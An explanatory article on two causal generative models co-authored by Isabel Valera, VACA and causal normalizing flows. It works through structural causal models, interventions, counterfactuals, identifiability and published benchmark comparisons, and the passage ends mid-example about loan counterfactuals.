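# Isabel Valera's causal generative models: VACA and causal normalizing flows

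## What does a model need to know to answer "what if" questions?

VACA and the causal normalizing flow are neural networks for causal inference. This part of statistics and machine learning estimates what happens, or would have happened, when somebody changes something. For example, a bank might want to know how repayments would change if it lent smaller sums, or whether it would have refused a particular woman a loan if she had been a man. The bank's records don't directly answer either question because they cover only what did happen.

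Isabel Valera, a co-author of both models, is professor of machine learning at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, and adjunct faculty at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Valera's group works on fair, interpretable and robust machine learning, according to the university's *Machine Learning group* page. *VACA* (Sánchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2022) presented the earlier model, and Pablo Sánchez-Martin and Miriam Rateike contributed equally to the paper. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023), whose first author is Adrián Javaloy, presented its successor.

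Both papers address how much an analyst can say about the effects of changes that nobody has made. The analyst has a table of observations and a diagram of which variable directly causes which, but has no experiments and does not know the equations by which the causes produce their effects.

### A chain of three variables

Both papers describe the process behind the data as a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations, one per variable, that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. Javaloy and colleagues use a small example:

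x1 = u1

x2 = 2·x1 + u2

x3 = 3·x2 + u3

Suppose u1, u2 and u3 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For illustration, x1 could be a person's education, x2 their income and x3 their savings, each measured in units above or below the average. The numbers are invented.

The x's are the observed variables, which the papers call endogenous. The u's are the exogenous variables, which are unobserved and account for whatever a variable's direct causes don't explain. For example, u2 stands for everything apart from education that makes one person earn more than another.

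The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes, here x1 → x2 → x3. It leaves out most of the detail in the equations, including the coefficients 2 and 3 and the fact that the relationships are linear. Much of what it does show about which variables depend on which comes from the missing arrows. Because there is no arrow from x1 to x3, education can affect savings only through income.

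A causal ordering gives even less information than the graph. It lists each variable after all of its causes, so the ordering for the chain is x1, x2, x3. This rules out any effect of savings on education, but education may also affect savings directly. The ordering allows three arrows, each of which may be present or absent, so it fits eight different graphs. VACA requires the graph, whereas the causal normalizing flow can start from the ordering alone. Both require that the graph have no loops, because variables that cause one another in a circle have no causal ordering.

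Causal sufficiency is the separate assumption that the u's are independent, which means that there are no hidden common causes. If rich parents paid for their children's education and also added to their savings, u1 and u3 would be correlated, and the assumption would fail unless the data included parental wealth.

### Seeing, setting and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about such a system into layers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these layers to seeing, doing and imagining. The chain is simple enough that we can work out an answer for each layer.

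The first type of question is about seeing: among people whose income happens to be 3, what is the average education? In the whole population, x2 has variance 2² + 1 = 5 and covariance 2 with x1, so the expected value of x1 is 2/5 of 3, or 1.2. People with high incomes are better educated than average, so income is evidence about education. Ordinary predictive machine learning answers questions of this type and needs only the joint distribution of the data.

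Suppose that somebody sets every income to 3, regardless of education. This is written do(x2 = 3), and the do-operator replaces the equation for x2 with the constant 3 and leaves the other equations alone. Average education stays at 0, since only u1 determines x1, while average savings change to 3·3 = 9. An interventional query is a question about how a population would be distributed if a variable were set to a given value.

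Confusing seeing a value with setting it can reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Physicians mostly give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one took it, 40% would. The drug looks effective in the records because physicians give it mainly to people who were likely to live anyway.

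Looking back is different again, because it concerns one observed case. Consider a person with the values (1, 3, 10), and ask what this person's savings would have been had income been 0. This is a counterfactual query, and Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous variables of the case. Here u1 = 1, u2 = 3 − 2·1 = 1 and u3 = 10 − 3·3 = 1.
2. Action: apply do(x2 = 0), so that the constant 0 replaces the equation for income.
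3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the inferred values. Education stays at 1, and savings come to 3·0 + 1 = 1.

The interventional query with the same setting has a different answer. If everybody's income were 0, average savings would be 0. This person would have 1, because abduction shows that they save one unit more than their income accounts for, and the counterfactual keeps that extra unit. The observation determines each u exactly in this chain, but in other models several values of u may fit the same case, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over them.

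No experiment can check the result for an individual, since the same person cannot have an income of both 3 and 0. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues wrote the equations themselves, so they can calculate that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug.

### Why a good fit does not settle the answer

In the two papers, the analyst does not have the equations that generate the data. Training a flexible model until its output has the same distribution as the data is not enough to answer "what if" questions, because quite different models can match that distribution.

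Turn the chain around, so that savings cause income and income causes education:

x3 = v3

x2 = (15/46)·x3 + v2

x1 = (2/5)·x2 + v1

If the new noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0, and v3, v2 and v1 have variances 46, 5/46 and 1/5, the joint distribution of the three observed variables is the same as in the original chain. More observational data therefore can't distinguish the two systems. But under do(x2 = 3), the reversed chain has average education of 1.2 and average savings of 0, compared with 0 and 9 in the original.

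This does not depend on the normal distribution either. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version with three on/off variables, in which each variable copies its neighbour with occasional errors. If an error occurs one time in ten at each step, then after the first variable is switched on, the last is on with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one, although both chains generate the same data. They also prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost every SCM, data from one layer leave some questions in the layers above it undetermined. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

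The causal graph supplies a good part of what is missing. Given the graph x1 → x2 → x3 and causal sufficiency, the distribution of the data splits into one factor per variable:

p(x1, x2, x3) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · p(x3 | x2)

To find the effect of do(x2 = 3), the analyst deletes the factor for x2 and sets x2 to 3 in the rest, which gives p(x1) · p(x3 | x2 = 3). Both remaining factors can be estimated from observations without knowing the coefficients, provided the data include incomes around 3. The reversed chain is no longer a candidate because its arrows point the wrong way. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the same deletion works for every intervention in every loop-free graph without hidden common causes.

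That last condition matters a great deal, and they regard it as too strict for most real-world settings. In another of their examples, a hidden variable influences both a treatment and its outcome. Two SCMs share the same graph, including the hidden link, and produce the same observational data, yet the probability of the outcome under treatment is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

A correct graph and no hidden confounders may still not be enough to answer a counterfactual query. In the original chain, the noise in savings could change sign at low incomes, so that x3 = 3·x2 + u3 when x2 is at least 1 and x3 = 3·x2 − u3 when it is below 1. People who save more than expected at high incomes would then save less than expected at low ones. Because a standard normal variable is symmetric around 0, this change affects neither the distribution of the data nor the effect of any intervention, but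 it can change counterfactuals. For the person with values (1, 3, 10), abduction still gives u3 = 1, but setting income to 0 now gives savings of −1 instead of 1.

| Model (all three fit the same data) | Average x1 under do(x2 = 3) | Average x3 under do(x2 = 3) | x3 for the case (1, 3, 10), had x2 been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Reversed chain | 1.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Original chain with the sign flip | 0 | 9 | −1 |

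The graph rules out the second row. Ruling out the third requires a further assumption about the form of the equations. Even a perfect randomized trial could not rule it out, because the first and third rows give the same value for every average a trial could measure.

The analyst wants identifiability, which means that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, insist that any precise causal claim requires it. They class VACA as a method that lacks it and the causal normalizing flow as one that obtains it by requiring monotonicity, meaning roughly that more noise always pushes a variable in the same direction. This requirement rules out the sign flip, but observational data of this sort cannot show whether it holds for real incomes and savings.

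### Autoencoders and flows

Much of the earlier work trained a separate network to predict each variable from its direct causes. Both papers argue that errors then accumulate along the graph. In the chain, if the network for x2 overestimates it by 0.5, even a flawless network for x3 will overestimate x3 by 1.5. VACA and the causal normalizing flow instead learn all the variables jointly, using different types of network.

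VACA is a variational autoencoder, a model made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a data point and returns a probability distribution over latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that summarize the point. The decoder turns values of the latent variables back into a distribution over data. The exact probability of a data point is an integral over all possible latent values, which is usually too hard to compute, so training maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability instead. The encoder does something close to abduction, but for the case (1, 3, 10) it would return a range of plausible latent values, and these need not be the true u's. VACA's contribution is to build the causal graph into both the encoder and the decoder.

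A normalizing flow is an invertible function, here a neural network T, that converts data points into draws from a simple distribution such as the standard normal. Because T loses no information, one can run it backwards to generate data, and one can compute the probability density of any data point exactly:

log p(x) = log p(T(x)) + log |det ∇T(x)|

The first term on the right is the log-density of the converted point under the simple distribution. The second term corrects for how much T stretches or compresses space around x. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log p(x) over the data.

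One suitable T for the chain comes from solving its equations for the noise, which gives T(x) = (x1, x2 − 2·x1, x3 − 3·x2). It sends (1, 3, 10) to (1, 1, 1), which is the abduction step. The determinant is 1, so the correction is zero and the log-density is about −4.26. The reversed chain also defines a flow, with its noise terms rescaled to variance 1. That flow assigns (1, 3, 10) the same log-density, because both chains give every point the same density. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no reason to prefer one chain to the other. The analyst has to choose between them beforehand by fixing the order in which the network treats the variables.

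## How does VACA simulate interventions and counterfactuals?

VACA is short for variational causal graph autoencoder. Its encoder and decoder are graph neural networks, in which information can pass from one variable to another only along the arrows of a given graph. To simulate an intervention, VACA deletes the arrows that point into the chosen variable and runs the rest of the trained network as before.

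### Passing messages along the arrows

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each node of its graph. In VACA the nodes are the observed variables. Each layer of the network updates all the states in three steps:

1. Each node receives a message from each of its parents, meaning its direct causes. A small neural network computes the message from the states of the two nodes.
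2. The node's messages are combined into one, for example by adding them up or taking the largest.
3. Another small network computes the node's new state from its old state and the combined message.

Each layer passes information one arrow further along the graph. In the chain from education (x1) to income (x2) to savings (x3), the state of x3 after one layer depends on the initial states of x2 and x3, but not x1. After two layers it depends on all three, because x2 has already received a message from x1. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues count only hidden layers, which are all the layers except the last. A node therefore receives information from its parents in a network with no hidden layers, and also from its grandparents if there is one hidden layer.

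Many graph neural networks use the same small networks for every node and arrow. An SCM has a different equation for each variable, so VACA can use a separate message network for each arrow and update network for each node.

### Latent variables in place of noise

VACA has one latent variable z for each observed variable x, and the latents are independent of one another. The encoder and decoder both use the causal graph, written as a table A of zeros and ones. The lower bound that VACA maximizes in training is the right-hand side of this inequality:

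log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z, A)] − KL(q(z | x, A) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, E is an average over latents drawn from q, and p(z) is a fixed starting distribution for the latents. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the data point from those latents. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z). During training, Sánchez-Martin and colleagues randomly deleted all the arrows into a node, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, and found that this improved overall performance.

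The latents stand in for the exogenous variables but need not equal them. For example, if the latent for savings were z3 = −u3 and the decoder computed savings as 3·x2 − z3, every answer would stay the same because the decoder undoes the sign change. VACA assumes only that each latent captures whatever its variable's parents leave unexplained. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, write that the difference between z and u does not matter as long as VACA matches the distribution of the data.

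That is not quite enough for counterfactuals, because the chain with the sign flip also matches the data yet gives wrong counterfactuals. The relabelling of the noise has to be the same whatever values the parents take. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (Chao, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2023) gives conditions for this, including that each variable is monotonic in its noise and that the encoding is independent of the parents. Under these conditions, an encoder and decoder that can reconstruct every data point to within some margin give counterfactuals that are accurate to within the same margin. The result covers encoders that return a single value, whereas VACA's returns a distribution.

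### How deep the two networks should be

Consider a triangle, with arrows x1 → x2, x1 → x3 and x2 → x3, and these equations:

x1 = u1

x2 = 2·x1 + u2

x3 = x1 + 3·x2 + u3

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives x3 = 7·u1 + 3·u2 + u3. The coefficient 7 is the sum of x1's direct effect on x3, which is 1, and its effect through x2, which is 6.

A decoder with no hidden layers can learn this formula, with z in place of u, and reproduce the data perfectly. But suppose we set x2 to 0 for a case with x1 = 1 and u3 = 0. The correct value of x3 is 1. The decoder returns 7, because deleting the arrow from x1 to x2 does not change the message from x1 to x3, which still contributes the full amount.

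With one hidden layer, the decoder can first compute h1 = z1, h2 = 2·z1 + z2 and h3 = z3, and then x3 = h1 + 3·h2 + h3. Deleting the arrow now removes 2·z1 from h2. With z2 set to 0 to represent the new value of x2, the decoder returns the correct value, 1.

Sánchez-Martin and colleagues prove more generally that the decoder needs at least γ − 1 hidden layers to capture interventions, where γ is the number of arrows in the longest directed path. Capturing the observational distribution requires only δ − 1 hidden layers, where δ is the largest number of arrows on a shortest path between two variables. The triangle has γ = 2 but δ = 1, because x1 also reaches x3 directly. The proof concerns which paths the network can carry separately, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use them correctly.

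The encoder must have no hidden layers. In an SCM, a variable's noise depends only on the values of that variable and its parents. In the chain, u3 = x3 − 3·x2, so education isn't needed to compute the noise for savings. A hidden layer in the encoder would let education influence the latent for savings. The encoder can still model complicated relationships, because the message and update networks inside its single layer can be any size.

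To test the rule for the decoder, Sánchez-Martin and colleagues varied the decoder's number of hidden layers and measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between samples from the model and from the true distribution. The MMD compares the similarity of points within each sample with their similarity across the two samples, and is close to zero when the distributions match. For interventions on a triangle, the MMD, multiplied by 100, fell from 48.5 with no hidden layers to 19.9 with one and 14.1 with two. On a collider, in which x1 and x2 both cause x3 and no path is longer than one arrow, the same figure stayed near 1 at every depth.

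These results fit the rule, but the missing path may not explain the whole improvement. The triangle's error on observational data also fell, from 21.8 to 9.2 and then 7.2, even though the weaker condition requires no hidden layers for that task. Deeper decoders are generally more flexible, which probably explains some of the improvement.

### Running the encoder once or twice

For an interventional query such as do(x2 = 0), VACA deletes the arrows into x2 and encodes the value 0 to obtain a latent for x2. It draws the other latents from p(z), then decodes all the latents together, with the arrows still deleted. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the population under the intervention. *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar graph autoencoder, developed at about the same time, that handles interventional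 queries but not counterfactual ones.

A counterfactual query concerns an observed case, so the other latents have to come from that case. This takes two passes of the encoder:

1. The first pass encodes the observed values with the complete graph. This is the abduction step, and VACA keeps the latents of every variable except the one to be changed.
2. The second pass encodes the new value with the arrows into its variable deleted. VACA keeps only the latent of that variable.

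The decoder then combines the two sets of latents, again with the arrows deleted. In the case (1, 3, 10) with income set to 0, if VACA's latents happened to equal the true noise, the first pass would give z1 = 1 and z3 = 1, and the second would give z2 = 0. The decoder would then return the correct savings, 3·0 + 1 = 1.

A trained VACA returns a range of answers because its encoder gives a distribution over the latents and its decoder adds noise. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues interpret this extra noise, which the SCM does not have, as uncertainty about the true SCM.

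The procedure also doesn't cover every counterfactual. Xia and colleagues point out that it handles only one intervention, applied to a case observed without intervention. It doesn't give the probability that a patient would survive with a drug and die without it, because that involves two interventions at once.

### The 2022 experiments

Sánchez-Martin and colleagues tested VACA on data generated from known equations, so they could compute the true counterfactuals. The collider graph has three variables. The loan graph has seven, including age, income and savings, and imitates credit applications. The adult graph has eleven and imitates census data on income. They trained each model on 5,000 cases and averaged the results over ten runs. They intervened on one variable at a time, using five different values, and measured the effects on the variables downstream.

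The table compares VACA with MultiCVAE, which trains a separate autoencoder for each variable, and CAREFL, a normalizing flow that uses only the causal ordering. It covers the linear collider and the two larger graphs. All errors are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The errors for means, standard deviations and counterfactuals are squared errors.

| Graph | Model | Observational MMD | Interventional MMD | Interventional mean | Interventional standard deviation | Counterfactual |
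|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | MultiCVAE | 30.4 | 44.7 | 13.3 | 46.6 | 87.4 |
| Collider | CAREFL | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| Collider | VACA | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| Loan | MultiCVAE | 90.4 | 213.7 | 12.2 | 65.8 | 41.0 |
| Loan | CAREFL | 22.1 | 27.4 | 6.7 | 50.1 | 11.2 |
| Loan | VACA | 2.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| Adult | MultiCVAE | 140.2 | 155.5 | 12.2 | 63.5 | 40.0 |
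| Adult | CAREFL | 31.3 | 34.3 | 12.5 | 41.3 | 1.2 |
| Adult | VACA | 4.5 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

VACA's clearest advantage is reproducing whole distributions. On the loan graph, its interventional MMD is about a quarter of CAREFL's, and VACA estimates the spread of outcomes much better. The spread matters as much as the average if a bank wants to know how many borrowers would be in serious difficulty after a policy change.

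The results for averages and individual cases are more mixed. CAREFL estimates the means more accurately on the collider graph, and its counterfactual error on the adult graph is less than a quarter of VACA's. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues note that CAREFL infers the noise exactly, while VACA approximates it and trains on a lower bound.

VACA has a lower interventional MMD than CAREFL in 12 of the 14 combinations of graph and equations in the paper's appendix. One exception is a collider with non-additive noise, where VACA scores 29.9 and CAREFL 9.1.

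CAREFL may have been at a disadvantage in some of these tests. Javaloy and colleagues found that its published code gives correct interventions only for variables without parents, but the 2022 experiments also intervened on variables with parents. In their 2023 comparison, which used a corrected procedure, VACA did far worse than CAREFL. *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (2024) reports that VACA also did poorly on all five of its synthetic SCMs, and attributes this to the limits of encoder-decoder models and graph neural networks.

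### When deleting arrows gives the wrong answer

Javaloy and colleagues also object to the way VACA performs interventions. They construct a triangle with these equations:

x1 = u1

x2 = x1²·u2

x3 = 2·x1 + x2/x1 + x2/x1² + u3

A decoder with one hidden layer, which satisfies the depth rule, could reproduce this SCM exactly as follows:

| Variable | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | h1 = u1 | x1 = h1 |
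| x2 | h2 = u1·u2 | x2 = h1·h2 |
| x3 | h3 = u1 + u2 + u3 | x3 = h1 + h2 + h3 |

If x1 = 2 and u3 = 0, the intervention do(x2 = 4) gives x3 = 4 + 4/2 + 4/4 + 0 = 7 under the true equations.

In the severed network, the node for x2 has the value 4 at every stage. The hidden layer therefore gives h1 = 2, h2 = 4 and h3 = 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, and the output is x3 = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12.

The error occurs because the node for x2 holds x2 only in the last layer. When x2 is 4 and x1 is 2, u2 must be 1, so h2 should be 2 and h3 should be 3, which would give the correct total of 7. Deleting the arrow puts the final value of x2 where an intermediate result should be.

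A network whose hidden layer computed x2 in full would avoid this problem. Its output layer could compute x3 from x2, and deleting the arrow would give 7. But both networks fit the observational data perfectly, so fit alone doesn't favor the one that computes x2 during training.

Javaloy and colleagues present the faulty network as one that VACA could learn, but they do not show that a trained VACA has learned it. Randomly deleting arrows during training might make VACA less likely to learn it, since the decoder then has to reconstruct real data with some arrows missing, but neither paper tests this.

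### Depth, hidden causes and identifiability

Sánchez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that long causal paths are difficult for VACA, because they require deep decoders and graph neural networks tend to perform worse as they get deeper. Their adult graph is an example. The main text gives its longest path as three arrows, but the appendix gives six, and the equations there contain a path from sex through education, working hours, work status, marital status and occupation to income. A path of six arrows requires five hidden layers, but the decoder they selected has four. They selected it for its fit to observational data, which would not necessarily reveal that the decoder is one layer short.

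VACA also needs the complete causal graph and assumes causal sufficiency. If the relationships among a few variables are unknown, or a hidden cause may affect them, the analyst can merge them into one node with a shared latent. The model then can't estimate how those variables affect one another. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues left for future work the question of how much errors in the graph or hidden causes elsewhere would distort the results.

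VACA has no guarantee of identifiability. Sánchez-Martin and colleagues accept that observational data and a graph leave some counterfactuals undetermined, but they cite their experiments and expect sufficiently expressive networks to approximate counterfactuals well. Greater expressiveness does not remove the ambiguity, since a more powerful decoder can also represent the chain with the sign flip. The experiments show how close VACA came for the equations tested, which is weaker evidence about an SCM whose equations are unknown. Xia and colleagues argue that an analyst should first check whether a counterfactual is identifiable, because an estimate of an unidentifiable one will probably be wrong and misleading.

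## What can a causal normalizing flow recover from data?

A causal normalizing flow is an invertible network that handles the variables in a causal ordering. Javaloy and colleagues prove that if such a flow matches the distribution of the data exactly, it also recovers the exogenous variables, apart from the units in which it measures them. That is enough to answer counterfactual queries. The proof rests on four assumptions:

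- The analyst knows a causal ordering.
- The causal graph has no loops.
- Causal sufficiency holds, so the exogenous variables are independent.
- The equations are smooth and invertible. For given values of a variable's direct causes, each value of its noise produces a different value of the variable, without jumps.

### Why only the units remain open

The theorem comes from Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, who studied when data allow only one reading of the unobserved quantities behind them. It concerns triangular monotonic increasing maps. Such a map computes x1 from u1, x2 from u1 and u2, and so on, and each x increases with its own u. Substituting the equations of the education, income and savings chain into one another gives an example:

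x1 = u1

x2 = 2·u1 + u2

x3 = 6·u1 + 3·u2 + u3

The flows have this form by design, and Javaloy and colleagues show how to rewrite any SCM that meets the assumptions so that it has the same form.

Suppose the true map turns noise u into data x, and a trained flow turns its own noise v into data with the same distribution. By the theorem, each component of v is then an invertible function of the matching component of u alone. For example, v3 could be 2·u3, but not u3 + u1.

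This follows from applying the true map from u to x and then the flow backwards from x to v. Inverting or combining triangular increasing maps gives another triangular increasing map, so the combined map from u to v is one too. By an older result, only one such map can carry a given distribution into another. Because the u's are independent and so are the v's, we can construct that map by matching them one at a time, sending each percentile of u1 to the same percentile of v1, and likewise for the rest. The combined map from u to v must therefore be this one-at-a-time matching.

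The change of units cancels in a counterfactual, just as a relabelling of VACA's latents does. If the flow has learned v3 = 2·u3, it must generate savings as 3·x2 + v3/2 to match the data. For the case (1, 3, 10), v3 is 2, and setting income to 0 gives savings of 0 + 2/2 = 1, which is the correct answer.

Javaloy and colleagues use the theorem to derive causal consistency, which means that the dependencies inside a perfectly fitted flow match the arrows in the true graph. In the chain, the flow's third output has to be x3 − 3·x2 in some units, which does not involve x1. So a perfectly fitted flow that started with only the ordering would show that education has no direct effect on savings.

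A causal normalizing flow could not discover the causal ordering, because a flexible flow can fit the same data in any order. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, get around this with a less flexible model, CAREFL, which allows a variable's causes only to shift and stretch its noise. For two variables with normally distributed noise, they prove that only one direction can fit the data if one variable's effect on the other is nonlinear and invertible. On 108 real pairs of variables, CAREFL picked the right direction 73% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for three other methods.

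### One layer, masked by the graph

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, which finite data and imperfect training do not produce. Javaloy and colleagues therefore looked for a network that would stay consistent with the graph even when the fit is imperfect.

Each layer of the flow transforms every variable with a strictly increasing function. A neural network of any size computes that function's parameters only from variables earlier in the ordering. If the analyst knows the graph, a mask removes every input to the network except the variable's direct causes. In the simplest, affine version, the layer subtracts one number from the variable and divides the result by another. For income in the chain, it would subtract 2·x1 and divide by 1.

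"Causal normalizing flows: from theory to practice" favors a single masked layer that runs from x to u. As with VACA's encoder, one layer is enough in this direction, and a second could let education influence the noise for savings. A network from u to x, like VACA's decoder, needs as many layers as there are arrows in the longest path of the causal graph.

A single layer from x to u still captures indirect effects because the flow generates data by inverting the layer one variable at a time, computing income from education and then savings from income. Generating data therefore gets slower as the number of variables grows, but training does not need the inverse.

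Javaloy and colleagues compared the designs on a chain of four variables, training each design five times. Networks from u to x that used the graph could not capture the SCM with fewer than three layers, the number of arrows in the chain. Networks from x to u fitted the data well with or without the graph, but using the graph made their estimates of average effects much more accurate. The single masked layer did best overall. This chain is a favorable test for a mask because it lacks three of the six arrows that its ordering allows.

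### Setting a value by changing the noise

To simulate an intervention, VACA deletes arrows, which can leave a wrong value in the middle of the network. A causal normalizing flow keeps every equation and changes the noise of the chosen variable instead. For the case (1, 3, 10) with do(x2 = 0), the steps are:

1. Run the flow on the case, which gives u = (1, 1, 1).
2. Replace income with 0, giving (1, 0, 10), and run the flow again. Keep only the second output, 0 − 2·1 = −2.
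3. Combine the two results into u = (1, −2, 1) and run the flow backwards. Education is 1, income is 2·1 − 2 = 0 and savings are 3·0 + 1 = 1.

The value −2 exactly cancels the effect of education on income. For an interventional query, the flow first generates a random case and then follows the same steps. The new value must be plausible, meaning that it has positive density in the original model. A flow trained on data without incomes near 0 would have to extrapolate.

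Khemakhem and colleagues give two algorithms for interventions. The first computes the variables one by one and is correct. The second, meant to be faster, finds the noise for the chosen variable as if all the variables before it were 0. In the chain, do(x2 = 0) then gives u2 = 0 − 2·0 = 0. But when the flow generates a person with education 1, it uses that education value, so income comes out as 2·1 + 0 = 2 instead of the requested 0.

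Average income and savings across the whole population would still correctly be 0, but the variance of savings would be 37 instead of 1, because education would still affect savings through income. That is why the published code works only for variables without causes. CAREFL's algorithm for counterfactuals avoids the error by using the observed values of the earlier variables.

### The 2023 comparison

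Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow with VACA and with CAREFL, which they fixed by giving it their own procedure for interventions. They tested the models on twelve sets of known equations, with 20,000 training cases for each. The table gives the root mean squared error of the counterfactuals for five of these sets, averaged over five runs.

| Equations | Causal normalizing flow | CAREFL | VACA |
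|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear triangle | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| Linear triangle | 0.21 | 0.14 | 7.22 |
| Linear chain of five variables | 0.08 | 0.46 | 6.06 |
| Linear collider | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Nonlinear graph of nine variables | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The flow had the lowest counterfactual error in ten of the twelve tests. It tied with CAREFL on the collider and had a higher error than CAREFL on the linear triangle. Its advantage over CAREFL was largest where the graph was missing many arrows, as in the five-variable chain. A triangle has every arrow that its ordering allows, so knowing the graph adds nothing to knowing the ordering. The flow was also much faster than VACA, training about 55 times as fast on the nonlinear triangle.

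VACA looks far worse here than in its own paper, where it did better than CAREFL on most measures of whole distributions. One reason is that the 2022 paper relied heavily on MMD, the measure on which VACA's results were strongest. The 2023 paper replaced MMD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability densities and severely penalizes a model for giving real data points a low density.

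The repair to CAREFL probably matters too, at least for the spread of outcomes after an intervention. It cannot explain the change in results on the collider, because the 2022 and 2023 tests there intervened on variables without causes. In 2022, VACA and CAREFL had similar counterfactual errors on the collider, equivalent to root errors of about 0.31 and 0.28. In 2023, VACA's error was 86 times CAREFL's, mainly because CAREFL's had fallen. Four times as much training data and different tuning may account for some of this, but neither paper tested why the results changed.

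All twelve sets of equations satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the comparison measures how well each model estimates answers that the data can determine. It does not test what happens when an assumption fails.

### Is one layer enough?

In *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024) object that a single layer limits which distributions a flow can fit. They trained a causal normalizing flow on a nonlinear dataset with four variables. The noise recovered for the third variable was clearly not normal, although the flow was built on the assumption that it would be.

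Their alternative generates the data in stages, following the causal ordering. In the chain, it would finish education first, then income, then savings. Each stage changes only its own variables and takes the finished values of their direct causes as input. Education can therefore affect savings only through income, however many layers each stage has. Zhou and colleagues report better results than the single-layer flow on causal inference benchmarks.

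Adding more affine layers with the same ordering does not help. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that such a stack is equivalent to one affine layer, so it still only shifts and stretches the noise. Another remedy is to replace the affine function with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. In tests by Javaloy and colleagues on two sets of equations, a single spline layer fitted the data better and gave better estimates of effects and counterfactuals.

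A flow that fits poorly in this way can still give accurate counterfactuals. In Javaloy and colleagues' version of the four-variable dataset, the third equation adds tanh(u3), which squeezes normal noise into the range from −1 to 1. An affine layer cannot undo the squeeze, and the flow's divergence from the true distribution was 0.29, compared with about 0 in most of the other tests. But its counterfactual error was only 0.02, because the squeeze only changes the scale of u3, and that change cancels when the flow computes a counterfactual.

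### Two models that no data can separate

Interventional queries do not need the theorem, since the graph and causal sufficiency are enough to answer them. Counterfactual queries also need monotonicity, as a version of the sign flip with a binary cause shows. Let x1 be either 0 or 1, let u2 be standard normal, and compare two equations:

Model A: x2 = u2

Model B: x2 = (1 − 2·x1)·u2

In model B, x2 equals u2 when x1 is 0 and −u2 when x1 is 1. As with the sign flip in savings, the two models give the same distributions in observational data and in a randomized trial. But if a person with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.5 had instead had x1 = 1, their x2 would have been 1.5 in model A and −1.5 in model B.

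A causal normalizing flow gives 1.5, because it can only represent x2 as increasing with its noise. If model B is true, the flow gets the sign wrong for every such person. It also finds no arrow from x1 to x2, although changing x1 would change x2 for almost everybody. If we added x1 to both equations, x1 would have a visible average effect on x2 in both models, but their counterfactuals would still differ, at 2.5 and −0.5.

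The problem is that rewriting an SCM as a triangular increasing map keeps the distribution of the data but can change which noise value goes with which outcome. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) explains that matching a variable's distribution given its causes does not determine that pairing.

If x1 were continuous, the smoothness assumption would exclude model B. An equation that increases with the noise at one value of x1 and decreases at another must either jump or become flat somewhere in between, and a flat equation is not invertible. A binary x1 has no values in between, so smoothness does not exclude model B. Many causes people ask about are binary, such as whether a patient received a treatment.

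The monotonicity assumption here means that people keep their rank. The person in the example is at the 93rd percentile among those with x1 = 0, so the flow also places them at the 93rd percentile with x1 = 1, while Model B places them at the 7th. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats such a rule as a choice that the analyst makes separately from fitting the data. Under suitable conditions, the increasing rule gives exactly one counterfactual model, but the analyst can choose a different rule. That choice has to be based on knowledge of the subject, such as a reason to think that a drug helps the strongest patients most.

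Rank is harder to define for a variable like an image, which has thousands of components with no natural order. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend counterfactual identification to such variables with flows that transform the data continuously over time.

### Categories and partly known graphs

Flows need continuous variables, but real data often includes discrete ones. Javaloy and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to each discrete value, so a 0 might become 0.37 and a 1 might become 1.82. Rounding down recovers the original value. They assume that each discrete variable is the integer part of a continuous one that meets the theorem's conditions.

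This works for distributions, but individual counterfactuals still depend partly on chance. Suppose a bank assigns loan instalments at random, and 50% of borrowers with large instalments repay, compared with 70% of those with small ones. The counterfactual question is whether a particular borrower who defaulted with large instalments would have repaid with small ones.

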